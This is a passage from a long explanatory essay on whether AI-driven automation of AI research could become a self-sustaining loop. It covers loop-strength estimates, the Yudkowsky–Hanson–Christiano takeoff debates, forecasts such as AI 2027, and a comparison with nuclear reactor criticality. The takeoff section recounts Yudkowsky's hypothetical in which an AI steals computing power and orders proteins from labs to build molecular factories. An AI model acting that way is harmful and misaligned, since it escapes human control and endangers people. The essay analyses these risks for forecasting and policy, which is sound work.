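|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
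| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The loop is already above the threshold if we use the highest published rate. But the rates don't all measure the same thing. The lowest comes from small models, and the highest covers the whole process of making a model, including the stages after initial training.

The 9% rests on self-reports, which METR distrusts. If engineers exaggerate their gains, the loop is weaker than 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't use self-reports. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by the value of one index point compared with running more AI. Older estimates put that value at 0.15 to 0.3, so one point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. No company publishes the spending share. If it were 10%, the strength of the loop would be only 0.1 to 0.2, and the loop would have to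 become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Even with the higher estimate, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending for the loop to sustain itself.

This method assumes that companies already divide their budgets optimally. During a rapid change they may spend too little on agents, and the 100-fold growth at OpenAI suggests that at least one company thought it had been spending too little. That growth also complicates the estimate of r. If a tenth of research spending goes on running agents and that part is growing 100-fold every six months, research effort is growing about 1.7 times as fast as the calibration assumes. If efficiency still only tripled each year, r would then be 0.6 instead of 1.

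Tadepalli asks about a later stage, when AI can do nearly all research tasks. The central estimates of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability are both above the threshold, but very uncertain. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

The high figure for capability depends on Tadepalli's assumption that the lengths of the tasks AI can't yet do follow a Pareto distribution, in which long tasks become rarer at a steady rate. Each doubling of the length that AI can manage then removes the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If a doubling took six months and removed 20% of them, the share that only people can do would fall from 10% to 6.4% within a year. But the last tasks may be hard for reasons other than length. For example, deciding which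 of two experiments to run might take an expert five minutes and still be beyond an AI that can write code for a week.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength, while people still do much of the work, and Tadepalli estimates the strength it would approach as AI took over. The loop's strength could be 0.6 today and pass 1 as people do less of the work. Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2 for r also applies to full automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's estimates as evidence that software progress has not historically been self-sustaining without help from AI, which is consistent with both results.

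### How the pace can double below the threshold

A weak loop can speed up progress a great deal as long as other sources of progress continue. Suppose new researchers and chips produce a gain of 10 units, and the strength of the loop is 0.6. The better AI that results adds another 6 units, which lead to 3.6 more, then about 2.2, and so on. The loop can't sustain itself because each addition is smaller than the last, but it still raises the total gain from 10 units to nearly 25.

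The same happens each year if researchers and chips keep growing at a steady rate. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the pace eventually settles at:

pace with AI = pace without AI / (1 − strength of the loop)

A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, and 0.6 multiplies it by 2.5. If Anthropic stopped hiring and buying chips, progress at either strength would gradually slow. METR's study didn't test this, because Anthropic's resources kept growing throughout the period.

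In the formula, a lasting speed-up of 1.6 times, which is roughly AI's part of METR's estimate, corresponds to a strength of about 0.4, somewhat below the 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues. Both figures could be exactly right, because the pace takes time to adjust and AI's contribution at Anthropic is still growing. But the formula only works once the pace has settled. A loop whose strength had recently risen above 1 would also pass through a stage where the pace had only doubled, so METR's result can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

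The formula also means that the same increase in strength has a larger effect when the loop is already strong. Going from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the eventual pace from 1.7 to 2.5 times its original level. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 raises it to 5 times, and 0.9 raises it to 10. A company could therefore see a tenfold acceleration before it reached the threshold, and an error of 0.2 in the measured strength matters far more near 1 than near 0.

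The companies could reduce the uncertainty without revealing how their methods work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial that compares a more capable model with a less capable one, rather than AI with no AI. Such a trial would directly measure how much each additional index point contributes to research. It might also be easier to staff than METR's, since nobody would have to work without AI.

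## Sudden or gradual: the arguments and the forecasts

The strength of the loop could pass 1 gradually, after years of visible acceleration, or suddenly, between one model and the next. People argued about which was more likely long before anyone could measure the loop. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a series of blog posts in 2008, and Yudkowsky and Christiano debated it again in 2021. Yudkowsky argued for a sudden takeoff both times. Hanson and Christiano also expected enormous changes, but gradual ones.

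### The hidden threshold

Yudkowsky's first premise is that self-improvement has a threshold. An AI whose work on its own design yields too little improvement soon stops improving, while one whose work yields slightly more keeps going. Developers could therefore add ability in small steps and see little happen until one step takes the AI past the threshold. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor.

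His second premise is that the AI could use its gains immediately, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing more computing power, without waiting for new chip factories. In his 2013 scenario, by the time the AI has used up these quick gains, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertise a 72-hour turnaround, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories and then much faster processors.

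One step of that scenario has since happened out of order. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program built only to predict protein structures, largely solved that problem before any AI could do much to improve itself. The threshold could still exist, but this is some evidence that abilities arrive one at a time.

Yudkowsky also sets out the opposite case, in which self-improvement fizzles. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. Suppose the return is the base-10 logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invests a million units gets 6 back. Reinvesting those 6 raises the return only to about 6.000003, so improvement effectively ends after one round.

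Even if there is a threshold, researchers may easily see it coming, because a loop below it can already make progress several times as fast. If the loop's strength rises slowly, they will notice a dramatic acceleration well before it reaches 1. They would get little warning only if it rose from, say, 0.4 to above 1 within a model generation or two, before the pace of progress had time to respond. The disagreement is therefore about how much a single new model can strengthen the loop.

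### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's best-known reason for expecting a big step comes from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, recently by evolutionary standards. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout. Yet humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. If a modest change in brain design had such large effects, a modest change to an AI might too.

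Yudkowsky also argues that if intelligence got exponentially harder to improve, each stage of human evolution should have taken far longer than the last. *Australopithecus* lived about four million years ago, *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago, so the second step took no longer than the first. He calls his own version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". He adds that humans got from farming to computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make equivalent changes to itself.

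Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology, which contributed at most a little to either for most of the period. When selection began to favour the abilities behind technology, those abilities improved quickly, because earlier selection for them had been weak and easy gains remained. AI companies train every model for usefulness and measure it constantly, so they are less likely to miss such large gains.

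Another reply is that much of the gap between humans and apes comes from culture. A person who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't invent writing, let alone a rocket. Language let people accumulate discoveries over thousands of generations, so a small improvement in the ability to learn from others could have had huge effects. Today's models already learn from most of what people have written, so AI can't make that leap again.

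The evolutionary record is still evidence against the view that intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve at every level. But it is weak evidence about intelligence above the human level, where there is no record, and about human engineering, which looks for improvements quite differently from natural selection.

### Effort and resistance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

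rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by how skilled that effort is. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If effort quadruples while resistance doubles, intelligence rises twice as fast. The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on what Bostrom assumes about its two parts. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lays the argument out in ten steps, which reduce to roughly these:

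1. When AI reaches the human level, resistance stays about the same or falls.
2. Effort rises, because such an AI attracts attention and money.
3. Within minutes to years, AI therefore reaches the "crossover", where most of its further improvement comes from its own work.
4. After that, effort grows with the AI's own ability, and resistance doesn't rise much.
5. So AI goes from the human level to superintelligence within minutes to years.

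The first step relies partly on resources that earlier systems have left unused. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a human-level AI might quickly become much better by reading the whole internet. A participant in the reading group asked why it wouldn't already have done so before reaching human level. That objection has held up well, because developers trained language models on a large part of the internet when the models could still barely write a coherent page, and they have been buying as many chips as they can. A system that reaches human level this way has already used up most of the easy gains Bostrom had in mind.

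More effort doesn't always bring faster progress, either. Government funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but the reading-group guide finds surprisingly little connection between funding and technical progress. Some of the progress curves are almost straight lines. This was a quick look at one field, where people did the research, and improving solar panels doesn't add to the research effort in the way that improving AI might.

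The third step is the most controversial, because a project usually produces very little of what it needs. In the guide's example, Google makes searching 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Such a loop would take an extremely long time to matter.

AI companies are much closer to the crossover than that. On the reading of METR's assessment in which AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, AI accounts for 0.6 of every 1.6 units of progress, or 38%. On this simple count, the crossover comes when the speed-up reaches 2. The crossover is a convenient marker, but the pace changes smoothly through it. Whether progress then accelerates sharply depends on the fourth step, the claim that resistance stays low. That again depends on r, and estimates of r fall on both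 sides of 1.

### Many small innovations

Hanson's main objection to Yudkowsky was that most growth in the history of technology has come from a very large number of small innovations. Each is useful in only a few places, and firms all over the world find them, copy them and sell them to each other. To overtake everyone else, he argued, one AI project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He made the same criticism of Bostrom's book.

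Yudkowsky calls the resulting scenario "combustion", but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed the description. In this scenario, the first human-level AI systems are expensive and do a small part of the world's thinking. As they get cheaper, they do more of it, and economic growth speeds up continuously everywhere. Hanson himself estimates that the output of an economy run by machine minds would double between once a month and once a year.

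Yudkowsky replied that past innovators could share their inventions but couldn't improve the brains that had produced them. An AI project that discovered a better way to think could install it in its AI, which a firm can't do with its employees. If a few deep insights into the design of minds matter more than thousands of small ones, the project that finds the deep ones first doesn't need to trade with anybody.

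### Weaker versions first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that does something extremely well, someone will probably build one that does it slightly less well. This argument doesn't depend on how many firms there are. An AI that makes research 1.5 times as fast should come first, then one that makes it three times as fast, then one that makes it ten times as fast. Even the weaker versions would be worth a lot of money, so companies have a strong reason to build them. By the time the strong version arrives, the world will have been changing quickly for a while.

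The argument for gradual progress can fail if a weaker version of the technology is useless, as half a bridge is. Before 1945, there was no bomb halfway in power between conventional explosives and nuclear weapons, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may be similar, and that adding the last missing piece could turn a mediocre system into an extraordinary one.

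In 2020 the research project AI Impacts reported on 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single step. The most extreme was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which brought thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram. Jumps this large are therefore possible but rare, and rarer than ten in 37 suggests, because the project looked especially at trends where people suspected a jump. Some of the ten happened because someone decided to build something far bigger than anyone had before, such as the steamship *Great Eastern*. A jump of that kind is less likely in AI, because several companies are already spending about as much as they can raise.

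### The record since 2020

Progress since 2020 has mostly been smooth, though it has sped up a few times. Chan and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. That is a big change, but models that could do tasks of ten minutes, an hour and several hours still came out in turn, and people used each one before the next arrived.

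The Christiano–Yudkowsky debate also produced a testable forecast. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short of gold in 2024, and systems from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but slightly weaker systems came a year before the successful ones, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

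Hanson's expectation of many specialised tools from many suppliers has held up less well, since a few general models now write code, translate and prove theorems. But no company has pulled away from the rest. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only four months.

So the gradualists have mostly been right that progress would come without a sudden jump, but wrong about its speed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". This doesn't rule out a later jump. Yudkowsky's threshold is the point where AI can sustain its own improvement, and if the loop's strength is still around 0.4 to 0.6, nobody has yet observed what happens there.

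### Forecasts from models of the loop

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper is the most detailed attempt to estimate how large a software explosion would be. Its model starts when AI can fully automate AI research. The three main assumptions are that software progress is then 2 to 32 times as fast as it was recently, that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before it reaches its limits. A year of progress here means roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency. They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

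Davidson and Houlden conclude that the explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but would be unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten years into less than one. Those are large effects, but far from infinite growth. In many runs, r starts below 1 or later falls below it, and the acceleration dies out. The weakest part is the estimate of the limits, which rests on guesses about how much better than the human brain a learning system could be. They acknowledge that guesswork affects the results.

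Chan and colleagues use a shorter calculation and find faster progress. They average Epoch AI's estimates for three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast, and what would have taken a year at the starting pace takes about five weeks.

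The result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers get in each other's way at all. With Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6 and the same r, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, so the tenfold acceleration takes about 20 doublings and a little over three years. Twenty doublings is a millionfold gain in efficiency, compared with about 500-fold for the nine doublings needed when λ is 1.40, so the loop is more likely to reach a ceiling before progress becomes ten times faster.

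### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

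The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group assumed AI would speed up research less in the meantime. A few months later, the group moved the dates closer again. Coding agents had improved faster than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his requirement for automated coding. According to the group, he had required AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced the three years to one.

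A requirement that one impressive model can cut by two thirds is a weak basis for a forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear what task length would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite length would. They also note strong disagreement about whether the doublings in task length will keep getting faster. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the assumption about doublings alone could move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

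For example, suppose full automation needs ten more doublings of task length and the first takes six months. If every doubling takes equally long, automation is five years away. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it is a little over three years away, and if each takes 10% more, it is about eight years away.

In August 2026 the group therefore added other methods, such as extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, and its dates moved only slightly. Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI's help, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than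 on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent progress in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Automation brings no further acceleration |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their gains accurately |
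| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 | The company's ratings are right |
| Extend the rising effect of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The effect keeps growing at a steady rate |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | The model is right apart from its parameter values |

The dates agree quite well, but they aren't independent, because nearly all the methods rely on about a year of data from Anthropic and several use the same METR estimate. If METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the total speed-up is correct, AI's part is only about 1.2, the value the group used for May in its slower model run.

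The last row is also questionable because even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the runs that match what happened is reasonable if the model is sound and events followed one of its faster paths. But such an unlikely result also suggests an error in the model, and a corrected model might not give the same dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and came to no firm conclusion.

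In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies were already saying.

### What experts and forecasters expect

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a 2025 pilot survey with a more precise question. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting other subjects, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute, a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and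 8% among the superforecasters.

The two groups then gave estimates for several hypothetical test results. If AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose only slightly, to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' rose to 18%, nearly matching it. Better scores on day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected them. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

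METR more recently found that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, which doesn't yet meet the survey's definition. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. If effective compute grew at twice the old rate in 2027, it would have to grow at four times the old rate in 2028 to meet the definition. The survey was very small, and METR warns that some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

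The groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. The survey asked about extreme events such as a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' were above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything people can, but the superforecasters were split on this. They also doubted that such AI would cause these events, because they expected physical limits and human intervention to get in the way.

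Severin Field and two colleagues found a similar division when they interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees largely agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who know more about unreleased systems but also have more incentive to believe in them.

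Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction* (Shapira, 2026). In the broad sense of the term, recursive self-improvement has already begun, so his forecast only makes sense for something stronger, such as AI that builds its successor without people. It isn't directly comparable with a forecast of a threefold acceleration, which could happen with people still involved, or fail to happen even if AI no longer needed them.

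In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano expects AI capabilities to start improving much faster within a year or two as AI automates its own research. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. His reasons are the acceleration METR measured and AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, which are the kind of early signs a gradual takeoff should produce. He has not adopted Yudkowsky's theory of a hidden threshold.

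The best-known argument for slower change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs as well as replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

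This is a good reason to doubt that global energy use will double within a year, but a weaker reason to doubt a fast loop, because in the loop the AI company is its own customer. Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models for research within days or weeks, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. A company could make several years' worth of AI progress while the rest of the economy was still adopting last year's model.

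### Gradual and still too fast

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether there would be a jump. For a government or a safety team, it is more useful to ask how much AI will change in the time they need to respond. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles every year, smoothly, without a jump. A law that takes two years to draft, pass and enforce would arrive after about 4.3 years' worth of progress at today's pace. If the legislature started two years later, AI would make about 17 years' worth of progress during the same process.

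Technological change could be very fast even if its pace didn't keep rising. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade once it can replace human researchers. They expect this even without a software feedback loop, and even if computing power soon stops growing. Hanson's gradual scenario could be faster still, since an economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year.

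Speed matters most where protection takes longer to arrive than the threat. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. In computer security, attack and defence are mostly digital, so AI could help defenders keep up, although they would still have to wait for people to approve and install fixes.

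The main advantage of a gradual takeoff over a sudden one is that it gives people more warning. But warnings are easy to miss if the most capable systems stay inside the companies, as 17 of the 25 researchers in Field's interviews expected. A year of steady progress inside a company could look to the public like a sudden leap. Even a government that saw the acceleration in time would need measures it could use quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that legal and physical safeguards can take years to build, so the government would have to start building them before the acceleration gave it a clear reason to.

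## The comparison with nuclear reactors

The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky used to illustrate a hidden threshold, has become one of the most common comparisons in the debate about self-improving AI. People use it to argue that a small step can make a harmless feedback loop dangerous, and that only people who understand the process can take that step safely. Reactor physics largely supports the claim about small steps, but the history of nuclear engineering offers more mixed evidence that safety requires understanding.

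### The multiplication factor

When a uranium atom splits, it releases energy and two or three neutrons, which are particles from its nucleus. Some of these neutrons escape or are absorbed by other materials, while others hit more uranium atoms and split them too. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission, so it corresponds to the reproduction number in AI. If k is 0.9, 1,000 fissions lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. The reaction continues at a steady rate if k is 1, which physicists call criticality, and grows if k is above 1.

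Even below criticality, a few uranium atoms are always splitting spontaneously. Each starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) fissions, which is 10 if k is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. An AI loop below its threshold multiplies progress by the same formula.

Above criticality, the speed of growth also depends on the time between one fission and the next:

time for power to grow 2.7-fold = average generation time / (k − 1)

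Power doubles in about 70% of that time.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Most neutrons leave the splitting atom at once, and physicists call them prompt neutrons. In *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on Canadian reactors, they make up 99.35% of the total and take 0.001 seconds to cause the next fission. The other 0.65% are delayed neutrons. They come from the fragments of split atoms, which release them almost 13 seconds later on average. The average generation time is therefore:

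0.9935 × 0.001 s + 0.0065 × 13 s = about 0.085 s

Fewer than one neutron in 150 is delayed, but delayed neutrons make the average generation about 85 times as long. The table shows the effect when k is 1.001.

| Neutrons | Average generation | Power doubles every | Growth in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.001 seconds | 0.7 seconds | About 10^26-fold |
| Prompt and delayed | 0.085 seconds | 59 seconds | About twofold |

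The contrast is even larger in Brigham Young University's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV* (2018), which assumes a prompt generation takes 0.0002 seconds. Power then grows by a factor of 117 in one second without delayed neutrons, but by only 1.2% with them.

Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it can't grow without them. At a k of 1.001, the multiplication factor for prompt neutrons alone is 1.001 × 0.9935, or about 0.9945. A chain of prompt neutrons alone would die out, so power can rise only as fast as the delayed ones arrive. Once k passes about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and the reactor is "prompt critical". In an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency, k is 1.012, a generation takes 60 millionths of a second, and power multiplies more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second.

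The margin of 0.65% applies to k, not power. A reactor running steadily has a k of exactly 1, whether it produces half a watt or enough electricity for a city. To raise the power, operators increase k slightly, wait, and then bring it back to 1. A more powerful reactor is therefore not necessarily closer to exceeding the margin, although heat and other effects of high power can change k.

A reactor also doesn't explode as soon as it crosses the margin. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) explains that growth gets faster in a regular way on both sides of it. Power would double about once a second at the margin, based on the figures in *CANDU Fundamentals*. Operators of TRIGA research reactors cross it on purpose to produce short pulses. The fuel lowers k as it heats up, which ends the pulse almost immediately. The outcome of crossing the margin depends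 on whether the resulting heat raises or lowers k.

### Chicago Pile-1

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in late 1942 under the stands of a sports stadium at the University of Chicago, with no containment building. They used graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium oxide. Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium.

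The team had already built thirty smaller piles that could not become critical. As the full-size pile grew, they left a metal foil near its centre every night and measured in the morning how many neutrons had hit it. This count grows towards infinity as a pile approaches criticality, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count and watched the result fall towards zero. The measurements below come from his report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952). The last column extends a straight line through each result and the one in the row above.

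| Layers built | Neutron count | Radius squared / count | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56, and the team stopped at 57. Simple straight-line forecasts of the critical layer are too low at first, so someone who relied on them would have become careful too early. The neutron count also gave plenty of warning, rising almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, before the reaction could sustain itself. An observer without a neutron counter, though, would have seen little difference between layers 56 and 57.

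On 2 December, the physicist George Weil pulled out the last control rod step by step. The rod was coated with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. After each step, Fermi correctly predicted where the neutron level would settle. In the afternoon he asked Weil to pull the rod out another foot and said that this time the neutron level would keep rising. With the rod fully out, k was 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from criticality to prompt criticality.

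In the usual account, the intensity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, to about 16,000 times its starting level. These figures are uncertain. Fermi's report gives a doubling time of about one minute with all the cadmium out, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) notes that the accepted starting time is now 11 minutes later, which would cut the run to 17 minutes. Either way, the reaction was slow enough for Fermi to follow with a slide rule.

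### Understanding and visible precautions

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that understanding prevented a disaster. The experiment lacked most of the precautions people now expect, such as inspectors, rulebooks and a safe location. But Fermi knew beforehand that the process was exponential, where it would become self-sustaining and what would happen if he went 0.65% further. If he hadn't known this, inspectors who didn't understand uranium could not have made up for it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI developers are in much greater danger, because nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model the pile.

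They also imagine the same pile without Fermi. One observer suspects that it would explode past some threshold. Another replies that every such process has a limit, and that scientists can't agree on where the threshold is. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a limit can be high enough to kill everyone nearby. They add that the experts' disagreement is a reason to stop, because nobody knows how far it is safe to go. This is a good argument for caution once there is evidence of a threshold, but it doesn't establish that AI has one, or that the margin beyond it is narrow.

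The pile had more precautions than the contrast suggests. There were three sets of control rods. One man stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and three others waited above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. Every group had rehearsed. An automatic rod stopped the reaction shortly before lunch because its trigger was set too low. According to Fermi's report, an automatic safety device also ended the successful run in the afternoon, although in other accounts Fermi ordered the shutdown.

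Those present trusted the physics more than the equipment. Norman Hilberry, the man with the axe, later said he "felt silly as hell", according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*. But the precautions were there in case the physics was wrong, and they also depended on the physics. The team knew that cadmium would stop the reaction and that delayed neutrons would give them time to use it. Fermi found that when one of the control strips was moved a centimetre from the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to rise or fall by a factor of 2.7. When the DuPont chemist Dale Babcock worried about control, Fermi had him sit down and run the reactor.

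The physicists' theory was also less precise than the story implies. Fermi concluded in his report that the earlier, smaller experiments had probably put k too low by 0.003 or 0.004. That is about half the margin to prompt criticality and at least five times the final excess of 0.0006. If the team had relied on those experiments, built the whole pile at once and aimed for a k of 1.0006, the true value would have been about 1.004, and power would have doubled in roughly six seconds instead of a minute or two. They corrected the error in time because they built in small steps and measured every day.

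Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Fermi could have been wrong. They write that if some unknown effect had raised k as the neutron intensity increased, the reaction might have grown too fast for anyone to stop. The pile reached only half a watt on its first run, and later about 200 watts, so the experiment gave little evidence about how a large reactor would behave.

### Surprises at larger scale

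The first large reactor began operating at Hanford, in Washington State, in September 1944. Its design power of 250 megawatts was over a million times the highest power the Chicago pile reached. The next day the chain reaction stopped on its own. It resumed some hours later, then began to fade again.

The cause was xenon-135, which forms as fission products decay. It absorbs neutrons so strongly that it pushed k below 1. With the reactor off, the xenon decayed and the reaction could start again. Barns are the unit for how readily an atom absorbs neutrons. In *Dale Babcock's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 1986), Babcock recalls that the highest known value was about 50,000 barns. The physicist John Wheeler had worried about absorption by fission products and calculated that the reactor could tolerate up to about 150,000 barns. The value for xenon-135 turned out to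 be about 3.5 million.

DuPont, which built the reactor, had enlarged the design from 1,500 fuel tubes to 2,004. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start-up* attributes the extra tubes to a chemical engineer's routine allowance of one third. Babcock remembers the decision as more deliberate, made after he and a colleague warned that the original design would probably fall short of its planned power. Some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The reactor eventually ran steadily with around 1,950 tubes, so it needed nearly all of the extra ones.

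Some of the best nuclear physicists in the world had failed to predict an effect that could stop their reactor. Spare capacity saved the project because DuPont had allowed for more than the effects physicists already knew about. Understanding also helped, since Wheeler had studied this kind of problem in advance and his team quickly identified the cause from the timing of the shutdown and recovery. But the surprise was also harmless, because it switched the reactor off. An unknown effect that raised k as strongly could have destroyed the reactor, and extra fuel would have made it worse.

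Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, exploded with a yield of 15 megatons. Its designers had predicted 6, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy, but they had treated lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium, as practically inert. Fast neutrons caused the lithium-7 to produce tritium too.

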